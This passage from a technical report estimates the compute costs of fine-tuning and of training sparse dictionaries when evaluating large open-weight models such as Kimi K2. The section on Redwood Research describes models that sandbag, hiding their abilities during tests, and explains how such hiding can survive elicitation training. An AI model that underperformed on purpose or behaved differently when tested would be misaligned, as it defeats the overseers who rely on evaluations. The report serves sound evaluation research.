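| The same, generating 200 tokens per second | 51 billion | 71,000 | 13,700 | 85,000 |

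The last row is there because long rollouts also slow generation. A rollout takes up memory in proportion to its length, so a chip can work on fewer long ones at once. When LMSYS replayed real coding-agent sessions on Kimi K3, eight GB300s produced at most 541 tokens per second, or 68 each. LMSYS's best result in a general serving test was 2,808 tokens per second per GPU, but that figure probably counts text the model reads as well as text it writes. Much of an agent's transcript is tool output, which the model can read faster than it writes, so a real agent run could fall anywhere between the last two rows. The chips may also sit idle while the agent waits for a program to finish.

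Based on Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2 at 128,000 tokens, attention would also add about 40% to the training arithmetic for a 20,000-token rollout and nearly triple it for a 100,000-token one. The table leaves out attention, so its totals for long rollouts are too low.

Full-length tasks take too much compute for this kind of training. If every rollout used the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt at The Last Ones, the 1,000-step run would take about 28 million H100-hours, nearly seven times the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2. Evaluators have to train on shorter tasks, or on pieces of long ones, and hope that the skill carries over.

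The formulas include tokens that the model learns nothing from. In the method Khatri and colleagues used, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt's score differs from the group's average. If all 16 fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts will have a success in only 1.6% of its groups. With 512 attempts per step, or 32 groups, that averages one useful group every two steps, while the other 63 groups use compute without teaching the model anything.

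A model can learn faster when the training task gives partial credit. Fireworks trained Kimi K3 on a number puzzle that gave credit for getting close to the target, and the model neared a perfect score within about ten training steps. On a grid game with no partial credit, it took longer to start improving, even though it was already winning about half the time. Designing a partial-credit score for a 32-step network attack takes expert work that GPU-hour estimates don't include.

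LoRA appears to be enough for most reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews several experiments in which it matched full fine-tuning, even at very low ranks. One proposed reason is that a score carries little information compared with a written example, so a small adapter can store all of it. LoRA also saves a lot of hardware. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, Jiang (2026) puts the minimum for full-parameter reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 Thinking at 288 A100s. Jiang also argues that a small change to a strong model can beat full training of a weaker one.

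Evaluators also need compute for failed runs. The long-reasoning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours across two models, and failed attempts added another 775, or 46% more. All the other training in the project took 327 GPU-hours.

### Runs on very large models

LMSYS's 12-hour LoRA run on Kimi K3 is one of the few published cases at this scale with enough detail to check. It used 64 GB300s (16 nodes of four) for 12 hours, or 768 GB300-hours. That is about 1,900 H100-hours if one GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, roughly the ratio of their 16-bit speeds.

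The run had 60 steps, which averaged 12 minutes each. Each step had 64 rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens, so the whole run produced no more than 15.7 million tokens. By the standard FLOP formula, generating that text and training on it takes about 18 H100-hours, or 1% of the GPU time the run used. The likely causes of the gap are the tiny batch, with one rollout per GPU, and the fixed work of switching the chips between training and generation. LMSYS was showing that its software trained the model correctly, and a larger batch would have made much better use of the same hours. An evaluator planning a small run should estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they are reserved, because the FLOP formula can be too low by a factor of 100.

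The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13 of 30 problems to 23, and it was still rising when the training time ran out. The 4,096-token limit also applied to the test, so a correct solution that exceeded it counted as a failure. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish sooner rather than from better mathematics. The result is still useful for elicitation because it shows how far a model's score under one set of conditions can fall below its score after a day of training.

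At Fireworks' price of about $65 for 860,000 training tokens, a run of this length would cost about $1,200, compared with $3,800 for 1,900 rented H100-hours at $2 each. For long runs, renting chips is cheaper. The 10.2-billion-token example would cost about $770,000 on Kimi K3 at the same price per token. Renting chips for it would cost about $36,000 if they reached the standard speeds, which is optimistic for a model of this size. A customer that large could presumably negotiate a lower price, but per-token services mainly suit small experiments.

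Full fine-tuning at this scale is also possible within a day. Feng and Bertoncini trained Kimi K3 for 50 steps on a long coding task and matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. They don't report how many GPUs they used, so the run's GPU-hours are unknown.

Researchers outside the large developers have already used a managed service for this kind of work. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) trained adapters on DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model through one, and on a small model using rented GPUs. All the training runs together took only about 210 GPU-hours, mainly because the answers were at most 512 tokens long.

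### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

The most ambitious published attempt to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model came from the model's own developer, OpenAI. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained the 120-billion-parameter version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

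They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a "7 figures USD" budget for GPU time. The paper does not report what OpenAI itself spent. Seven figures covers a wide range. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or about 90 runs of the 5,600-hour example. Just under $10 million buys nearly five million hours, more than the whole pre-training of Kimi K2 would take at the standard speed.

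In both fields, the researchers took a nearly finished version of the model, continued its reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own methods on tasks from that field, and compared the result with other models. They also made a version that no longer refused harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and internal question sets. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are practice problems in breaking into computer systems, and held back the professional-level ones for the test.

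Training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The trained model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, then one of the company's strongest models, by one point on one benchmark and scored lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

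The cybersecurity training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of the model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed actions added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early, and the model had already had extensive training as an agent.

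Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to what other open models could already do. They said they might have underestimated the model because the training sets were small, the agent software was simple, and they did not try to restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. They did not fine-tune the competing open models, so those models' scores were probably too low as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback on the work.

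The cybersecurity result is a poor guide to current models. Kimi K3 has completed a whole simulated network attack without special training, and specialised training has more to build on when a model can already handle long tasks. The result is still useful for planning budgets. OpenAI had more compute, better software and more experience than almost any outside evaluator, and it still named data and agent software as possible limits on its results.

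### Is fine-tuning always under 1% of pre-training?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. They reviewed published techniques and ran no experiments. Teaching a model to use a web browser had taken about 0.01% of its pre-training compute, and training one to follow instructions about 0.3%. Exceptions in their table included learning from a larger model's explanations, which took about 2.5%, and further training on a large collection of scientific text, which took about 10%.

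They measured each technique's benefit by how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques this was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than twenty times. The estimate mattered for policy because it meant that people who could never afford to build a leading model could afford to improve one.

The estimate still holds easily for supervised fine-tuning. The model has the same number of active parameters in pre-training and fine-tuning, so the ratio of compute between them is the ratio of tokens. For Kimi K2, 1% of the pre-training data is 155 billion tokens, far more than any evaluator is likely to collect. Reinforcement learning can exceed 1% of pre-training compute, as the table shows.

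| Case | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2, supervised, 100 million tokens | 0.0007% |
| Kimi K2, reinforcement learning, 20,000-token rollouts | 0.14% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2, reinforcement learning, 100,000-token rollouts at 200 tokens per second | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 3.75% |
| $1 million of H100 time, compared with Kimi K2 | 12% |

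The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million in total. During part of that post-training, the model learned from DeepSeek's separate R1 reasoning models. The 5,000 hours can't include the training of the R1 models themselves, because Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero alone at 100,000 GPU-hours. They also note that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. The 2023 estimate is therefore out of date as a description of what developers do, but it remains a fair guide to what most outside evaluators will do, largely because they can't afford more.

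### How much training is enough?

In 2024 METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks to measure how much post-training and agent improvements add. The raw pre-trained model succeeded 5% of the time. A version that had been through OpenAI's post-training succeeded 30% of the time with the same simple agent program. That is a gain of 26 points before rounding, about the same as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then gave the agent better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions. These changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

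The result suggests that a developer's own post-training captures most of the easy gains, though METR was rightly cautious about this conclusion. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed only supervised training, and it never used human demonstrations to train the model that chose the actions. It had also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so the 26-point figure may be too high. The 8-point figure measures what better tools and selection can add, and reinforcement learning with full access to the weights could add more. The result also assumes that the developer was trying to make the model good at the tasks. Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at writing exploits, so the gap between the released model and a fine-tuned version could be much larger there.

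In separate guidelines, METR proposes a stopping rule based on why the model fails. Evaluators should fix all spurious failures, such as refusing, misreading a tool's format or stopping with most of the budget unused. When a failure reflects a real limit, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, they should make a serious attempt to fix it on a set of practice tasks. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or have dealt with the top five and keep finding new ones. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not carried out a full evaluation with them. Still, unlike a fixed number of GPU-hours, the rule adjusts the amount of work to the failures found in the transcripts.

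Khatri and colleagues offer a more quantitative approach. Over more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that success rates in stable reinforcement learning runs follow an S-shaped curve:

*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the success rate after *C* GPU-hours of training, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. The run reaches half of its possible gain at *C*mid, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching half. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it correctly predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

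An evaluator could fit the same curve and report the estimated ceiling along with the score, but two of their other findings limit how much that would prove. First, early results were too unstable to fit, so they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and many outside projects would end before that point. Second, the ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings. A flat curve may therefore mean only that this recipe has reached its limit.

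Supervised fine-tuning is more often limited by data. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared spending a fixed budget on a few accurate labels with spending it on many error-prone ones that each cost a tenth as much. The cheap labels worked best on very small budgets, the accurate ones on large budgets, and a mixture in between. Larger models needed fewer examples. Between 256 and 1,024 accurately labeled examples brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but did not work reliably on an 8-billion-parameter one. The tasks were all simple questions with two possible answers, so the numbers won't transfer directly to writing exploits or planning experiments.

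Expert-written training examples can cost far more than the compute needed to fine-tune on them. Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on a thousand examples of 2,000 tokens each takes about half an H100-hour, which costs around a dollar. If an expert charges $100 to write and check each example, the set costs $100,000. More compute would not help an evaluator facing these costs.

### When more training doesn't help

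*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when an elicited score can serve as an upper limit on what a model will do. It treats misuse by people separately from the risk that the model itself holds back during a test.

To test for misuse, the testing team needs at least as much skill and labour as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch a lone terrorist, but they don't outmatch the entire research community, whose methods keep improving. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict the model if the result is worrying. Evaluators can also retest an open-weight model, but nobody can withdraw the released weights.

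A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, is a harder case. Fine-tuning should remove this behaviour if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, if the scores penalise it, and if training actually finds the better behaviour. Each condition can fail:

- An evaluator with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five. If the model sandbags only on one of the test tasks, training never touches the problem.
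- Human examples may teach a worse method than the model's own. Redwood points out that AI agents on one set of research tasks check their score about eight times as often as people do, so copying people could make them worse.
- In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying the strategies that work, and the training can't reward an attempt that never happens.

More GPU-hours don't directly fix any of these problems. The remedies are more varied tasks, human suggestions about what to try, and checks that the model follows those suggestions. However, Redwood expects that a few examples would often be enough to stop simple sandbagging, much as a few are enough to stop refusals.

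Reinforcement learning can also hide an ability by accident. After Raj and colleagues trained their model with rewards for mathematics, science and instruction-following, it replied in English to 92% of reading questions in Indian languages, up from 9%. Its score on those questions fell, although it appeared to understand the texts as well as before. An evaluator should therefore test a fine-tuned model only on the skill it was trained for and use the original model, or a separate run, for anything else, which means each additional skill needs its own share of the compute budget.

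Evaluators can test their elicitation method by training a copy of the model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether the planned training recovers the skill without the password. METR and Redwood both suggest this test. It adds at least two fine-tuning runs and shows whether the budget is enough to undo one known kind of hiding. A failure shows that the planned training is inadequate, but a pass is only encouraging, because a password lock may be easier to remove than a habit the model acquired in ordinary training.

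### What a stated budget supports

A limited result is still useful. Few real adversaries have unlimited resources, and an evaluator who states the budget can make a claim about adversaries with similar means. Suppose a team spends 5,600 H100-hours, or about $11,000, fine-tuning Kimi K2 and raises its success rate on a set of tasks from 10% to 25%. That shows the model can reach at least 25%. It is also evidence that another group with the same money, comparable skill and similar data would not do much better, though it is very weak evidence about what a group with $1 million could do.

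The second claim is stronger if the score levelled off under several training recipes than if it was still climbing, as it was in LMSYS's run on Kimi K3. The claim also weakens over time as training methods improve and compute gets cheaper, so evaluators usually add a safety margin. The size of that margin is a judgement, because nobody has good measurements of how much later methods add to models of this size.

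Developers' reports often lack the figures readers need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's commitment to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the people it is worried about. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this point and asked for specifics, including how much compute it used for fine-tuning. An outside evaluator can publish the number of tokens, the GPU-hours including failed runs, the source of the data and the full training curve. METR also proposes that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that a second team try to prove them wrong. If the model has open weights, the second team can do this without anyone's permission, provided it has enough compute to repeat the work.

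## Training sparse dictionaries on a large model

A fine-tuned model's score shows what the model can do, but not which information it used or whether it recognised that it was being tested. Interpretability researchers look for evidence of both in the model's activations, but each activation is a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning of its own. Many researchers think that models store concepts as directions, which are particular combinations of those numbers, and that a model can store more concepts than an activation has numbers by using directions that overlap only slightly. Any one piece of text involves few of these concepts.

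A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions learned from a model's activations. Adding up a few of these directions roughly reproduces any given activation. Researchers usually learn a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a simple two-layer network. They don't specify which concepts it should find, so it can find ones that an evaluator did not think to test for. This is also why training a dictionary takes far more compute than training a probe, which detects one concept chosen in advance.

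### From activations to a dictionary

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on billions of tokens of existing text. The model only has to read, which is much faster per token than writing.
2. Record the activation for every token at a chosen place in the model. The usual choice is the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Some teams also record the outputs of the attention step and of the experts inside each layer.
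3. Shuffle the activations and train the autoencoder to reproduce them under a rule that limits how many directions it can use at once.
4. Check the reconstructions on text that the autoencoder has not seen.

For an activation *x*, the autoencoder computes

*f* = σ(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

The first line is the encoder, which gives every dictionary entry a strength. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each entry's direction (a column of *W*dec) by its strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction *x̂*. The *b* terms are constants also learned during training.

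The sparsity rule comes in several versions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used one called TopK, in which σ keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to minimise the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, instead let the autoencoder learn a separate threshold for each entry and penalised it for every entry that passed:

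loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active entries)

A larger λ gives sparser and less accurate reconstructions. TopK is easier to set up because the team picks the number of active entries directly, while thresholds let that number vary from token to token.

Reconstruction accuracy has two standard measures. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. The second is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the splice cost. The second measure is more demanding because a small error in the residual stream can affect every later layer.

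### The cost for Kimi K2

Let *N* be the model's active parameters, *T* the number of tokens, *d* the hidden size and *M* the number of dictionary entries. The costs are then:

- Running the model: 2 × *N* × *T* FLOPs
- Training the dictionary: 6 × 2 × *d* × *M* × *T* FLOPs
- Storage: *T* × *d* × 2 bytes, in 16-bit format

The second formula is the ordinary training rule. Each entry has *d* numbers in the encoder and *d* in the decoder, so a dictionary of *M* entries has 2*dM* parameters. By default, the computation for each token uses all of them.

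The standard example here is a dictionary with 2²⁰ (about 1 million) entries, trained on 8 billion tokens. The example uses the model described in *Kimi K2*, which has a hidden size of 7,168 and 61 layers. Running the model on those tokens takes about 710 H100-hours. The dictionary has 15 billion parameters, almost half as many as Kimi K2 uses per token, and training it takes about 1,000 H100-hours.

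| Scope | Running the model, H100-hours | Training dictionaries, H100-hours | Total | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 710 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 115 TB |
| One site in all 61 layers | 710 | 61,000 | 62,000 | 7 PB |
| Three sites in all 61 layers | 710 | 183,000 | 184,000 | 21 PB |

At $2 per H100-hour, a job covering one layer costs about $3,400, and a job covering one site in every layer costs about $124,000. The model only has to run once, however many layers the team records, so training the dictionaries takes almost all the compute in the larger jobs. The 61 dictionaries together have about 920 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model.

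Training a single dictionary takes 240 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on one node of eight H100s. The model needs its own node or nodes, but a team that stores the activations can release the model's nodes before it starts training the dictionary.

Running Kimi K3 takes more compute, about 2,300 H100-hours, but training each dictionary takes the same amount as before because the two models have the same hidden size. Training a dictionary at one site in each of Kimi K3's 93 layers would take about 95,000 H100-hours and 11 PB of storage.

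It is easy to overlook the compute needed to choose a sparsity level and label the dictionary's entries. Teams rarely know the right sparsity level in advance, so they train several versions of each dictionary, and each version takes another 1,000 H100-hours. Training also leaves the entries unlabeled, so researchers commonly have a language model read texts that activate an entry, write a description, and then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it. If this took 5,000 tokens per entry, labeling a million entries with Kimi K2 would take about 440 H100-hours.

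### Comparison with Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the open-weight Gemma 2 models, provides a check on these figures. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It contains more than 400 dictionaries, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Counting versions with different sparsity levels separately, there are over 2,000.

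Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The team's announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), put the total at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That model trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs, so the two estimates agree.

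Adding up the dictionary formula's estimates for the individual dictionaries gives nearly the same answer. The biggest group in the release is 126 dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, one for each of three sites in 42 layers, with 131,072 entries and 8 billion training tokens each. Training this group at each of five sparsity levels takes about 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs, and the other dictionaries bring the total to about 6 × 10²². Each million-entry dictionary on Gemma 2 9B took exactly as much arithmetic as a dictionary in the Kimi K2 example, because Gemma's hidden size is half as large but the team used twice as many tokens.

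At the standard speed, training all of Gemma Scope would take about 90,000 H100-hours. Training dictionaries for one site in every layer of Kimi K2, at a single sparsity level, would take about two-thirds as much. The compute needed for a dictionary depends on the model's hidden size, and Kimi K2's is only twice that of Gemma 2 9B, even though the model has over a hundred times as many parameters.

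The standard speed, 20% of the chips' peak, is probably too low for this job. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of peak on a dictionary with 131,072 entries. An autoencoder is two large matrices, with no experts to route tokens between, so it is much easier to run efficiently than Kimi K2. At half of peak speed, each Kimi K2 dictionary would take about 400 H100-hours instead of 1,000.

The formula also matches reported storage use. Lieberum and colleagues report that 8 billion activations from one site in Gemma 2 9B take about 100 TiB (roughly 115 TB). This is the same as for Kimi K2, because they stored half as many numbers per token but used a 32-bit format, which takes twice the space of a 16-bit one. The whole project filled about 20 PiB (22.5 PB).

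Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, published in December 2025, is larger than the original Gemma Scope and covers all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 PB of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters, but did not publish a compute figure. Part of the growth comes from wider use of transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a layer computes and not just its activations. The original release had one set of transcoders, for the smallest Gemma 2 model. The new technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, along with new dictionaries that span several layers.

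The compute needed to train multi-layer dictionaries grows quickly with the number of layers they cover. In the most thorough version, an entry found at one layer can contribute to every later layer, so the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. Kimi K2 would require 1,891 decoder matrices instead of 61. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of this kind only for their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they linked only four layers.

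The team made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the original models' dictionaries further on conversations, which was faster than starting again. An evaluator who has fine-tuned Kimi K2 could probably update an existing dictionary in the same way.

### Other sizes and cheaper methods

The million entries and 8 billion tokens are mid-range choices among published dictionaries, which vary widely in size and training data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest of which has 35 billion total parameters. Its widest dictionaries have 64 entries for every number in the activation. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained them on only 0.5 billion tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses four entries per number and about 16 passes over 5 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with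 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens.

The table applies each recipe to one layer of Kimi K2.

| Recipe | Entries | Tokens | H100-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | 29,000 | 5 million | under 1 | 72 GB |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 459,000 | 0.5 billion | 72 | 7 TB |
| Standard example | 1 million | 8 billion | 1,700 | 115 TB |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 40 billion | 84,000 | 570 TB |

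With the *Qwen-Scope* recipe, an evaluator could cover all 61 layers of Kimi K2 in about 1,700 H100-hours, the same compute that one layer takes in the standard example. Nobody has published a comparison on a model of this size, so the quality of the result is unclear. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so dictionaries that are large enough for a 35-billion-parameter model may be too small for Kimi K2.

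A larger dictionary also takes more data to train. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as *M* to the power 0.65. Training compute therefore grows as *M* to the power 1.65, so doubling the number of entries roughly triples the compute.

Measured compute use can differ from these estimates for reasons unrelated to model size. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours to train a dictionary on one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 352 A100-hours for one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both dictionaries used the same text and the same ratio of entries to hidden size. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so these figures are roughly 40 and 120 H100-hours. The paper doesn't explain the threefold difference, and a planner should allow for a similar margin.

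#### Skipping the zeros

Most of the arithmetic in the standard formula involves entries that are set to zero. With TopK, the encoder still has to calculate a strength for all million entries to find the largest ones, but the decoder and the whole backward pass need only the few active entries. A program that skips the rest does about a sixth of the arithmetic, which would cut the training of one Kimi K2 dictionary from 1,000 H100-hours to about 170. The actual reduction is smaller because chips handle scattered calculations less efficiently than large dense ones. McDougall and colleagues used such routines for their multi-layer dictionaries and reported that the arithmetic then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

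#### Storing fewer activations

A team can also train on the same activations several times. For *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many different activations it included. Reconstruction improved quickly with more different activations, then levelled off. Beyond that point, repeating old activations worked almost as well as adding new ones. Their recommended settings reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

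The number of distinct activations needed grew with dictionary size, from 20 million for 16,000 entries to 160 million for 128,000 entries. If that trend continued, a million entries would need about 1.3 billion activations, and the standard example would repeat them about six times to reach 8 billion. Storage would fall from 115 TB to 18 TB, and the compute for running the model would fall from 710 H100-hours to about 115. This is a long extrapolation, to a dictionary eight times larger than any tested and a model over a hundred times larger.

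Evaluators also have a particular reason to be careful with repetition. It can't teach the autoencoder a concept that is missing from the stored activations, as Koriagin and colleagues point out. If a concept appears independently on one token in a billion, there is a 28% chance that 1.3 billion tokens don't contain it, and almost no chance that 8 billion don't. Such a concept barely affects the average reconstruction error, so the standard checks would not reveal that it was missing. Many of the concepts that evaluators care about, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be rare in ordinary text. Adding transcripts likely to contain them would take less compute than adding billions of tokens of web pages.

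#### Streaming instead of storing

Instead of storing activations, a team can stream them, training the autoencoder on activations as the model produces them. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. A group that size from Kimi K2 would take about 15 GB, so a streaming job could shuffle it in a node's ordinary memory. However, the team has to keep the model loaded throughout training and run it again whenever it retrains a dictionary with different settings.

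Lieberum and colleagues chose to store activations, having calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Outside groups that pay commercial prices may find storage more expensive. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing one layer's activations (115 TB) costs $2,300 a month, while running Kimi K2 on the 8 billion tokens needed to generate them costs about $1,400. Storing activations for all 61 layers (7 PB) would cost $140,000 a month.

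Streaming every layer at once takes about 15 TB of memory for the 61 dictionaries, nearly as much as full fine-tuning of the model. Streaming one layer at a time needs far fewer chips but repeats much of the computation. Each run can stop at the layer being recorded, so the model runs half its layers on average, and the 61 runs together take about 22,000 H100-hours.

In principle, a team could avoid both problems by working upward through the model, because each layer's only input is the residual stream from the layer before it. The team could store one layer's activations, train a dictionary on them, use them to compute the next layer's activations, and then delete them. It would never need to store more than two layers' activations, or 230 TB, and would run each layer only once. The team would need custom software and would have to keep the tokens in order in the stored files.

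### Dictionaries on very large models

The first dictionaries on models of this class came from developers studying their own closed models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, described three dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. They included entries for famous people, landmarks, errors in code, flattery and deception. Strengthening an entry changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Anthropic did not publish the model's size or the compute it used.

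About 65% of the largest dictionary's 34 million entries were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest dictionary. Training a dead entry takes as much compute as training a live one, so a large share of the compute used on the largest dictionary was wasted. A month later, Gao and colleagues published their dictionary on GPT-4, in which only 7% of the 16 million entries were dead. They had set the encoder's starting values to match the decoder's and added a term to the loss that gives dead entries a training signal.

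Published dictionaries on open models above 100 billion parameters are still rare. The clearest examples are two dictionaries on DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, which the interpretability company Goodfire described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). One was trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. Goodfire released both publicly but did not say what they cost to train.

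The R1 dictionaries contain entries for behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as going back to try another approach. Unexpectedly, strengthening an entry at the start of R1's reasoning had no useful effect until the model had written its usual opening phrase, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this phrase as part of the prompt.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives a second example, recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the reference model, for 3 billion tokens. An eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes finished in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. The running formula gives 270 H100-hours for the same job. Goodfire does not name the GPU, but if it was similar to an H100, the team got a little over half the standard speed. At that rate, 8 billion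 tokens would take about 1,270 GPU-hours instead of 710.

The recorded activations took up about 33 TB after compression, while the formula gives 43 TB. Goodfire then trained a dictionary on them and used it to steer the model's reasoning during a coding task. The company did not publish the dictionary's size or training cost, so there is no complete cost figure for a dictionary on a trillion-parameter model.

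Goodfire gives more detail about the engineering. Simple code, which it says runs at 100 tokens per second, would have taken about a year to do the job, so the team modified SGLang, an open-source program for running models at high speed. SGLang is fast because it batches unrelated texts together, cuts long texts into pieces and splits the model over eight GPUs, but these steps make it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. The team's code had to label every activation with its source afterwards.

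Saving the data was the other difficulty, because a GPU can't process text while it waits for a disk. The code first copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, and separate processes then moved it to ordinary memory and finally to disk. To keep the changes small, the team recorded activations only at a point where the eight GPUs had combined their results.

At Goodfire's speed, one layer produces about 200 MB of activations per second on each node, which ordinary shared storage can handle. All 61 layers would produce about 12 GB per second, twice the highest write speed Feng and Bertoncini reached when saving checkpoints of Kimi K3. A team that wants activations from every layer would have to slow the model down, compress the data heavily or stream it.

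Most outside groups don't need to train a dictionary if someone else publishes one. In 16-bit format, a million-entry dictionary for Kimi K2 takes 30 GB, and using it adds little to the compute needed to run the model. But R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run, according to Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, so Goodfire also released databases of the texts that most strongly activate each entry in its R1 dictionaries.

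### What a dictionary can miss

Researchers who train dictionaries have several reasons to doubt that a bigger one reliably gives a better understanding of the model, which makes the extra compute harder to justify.

The most basic limitation is that dictionaries are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own, and found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get an entry. Increasing the size also brings diminishing returns. In experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, using eight times as many entries raised the variance explained from 65% to 72%. Gao and colleagues found that their results fit best when they assumed some error would remain at any dictionary size, perhaps because part of each activation is noise or has a structure that a sum of directions can't capture.

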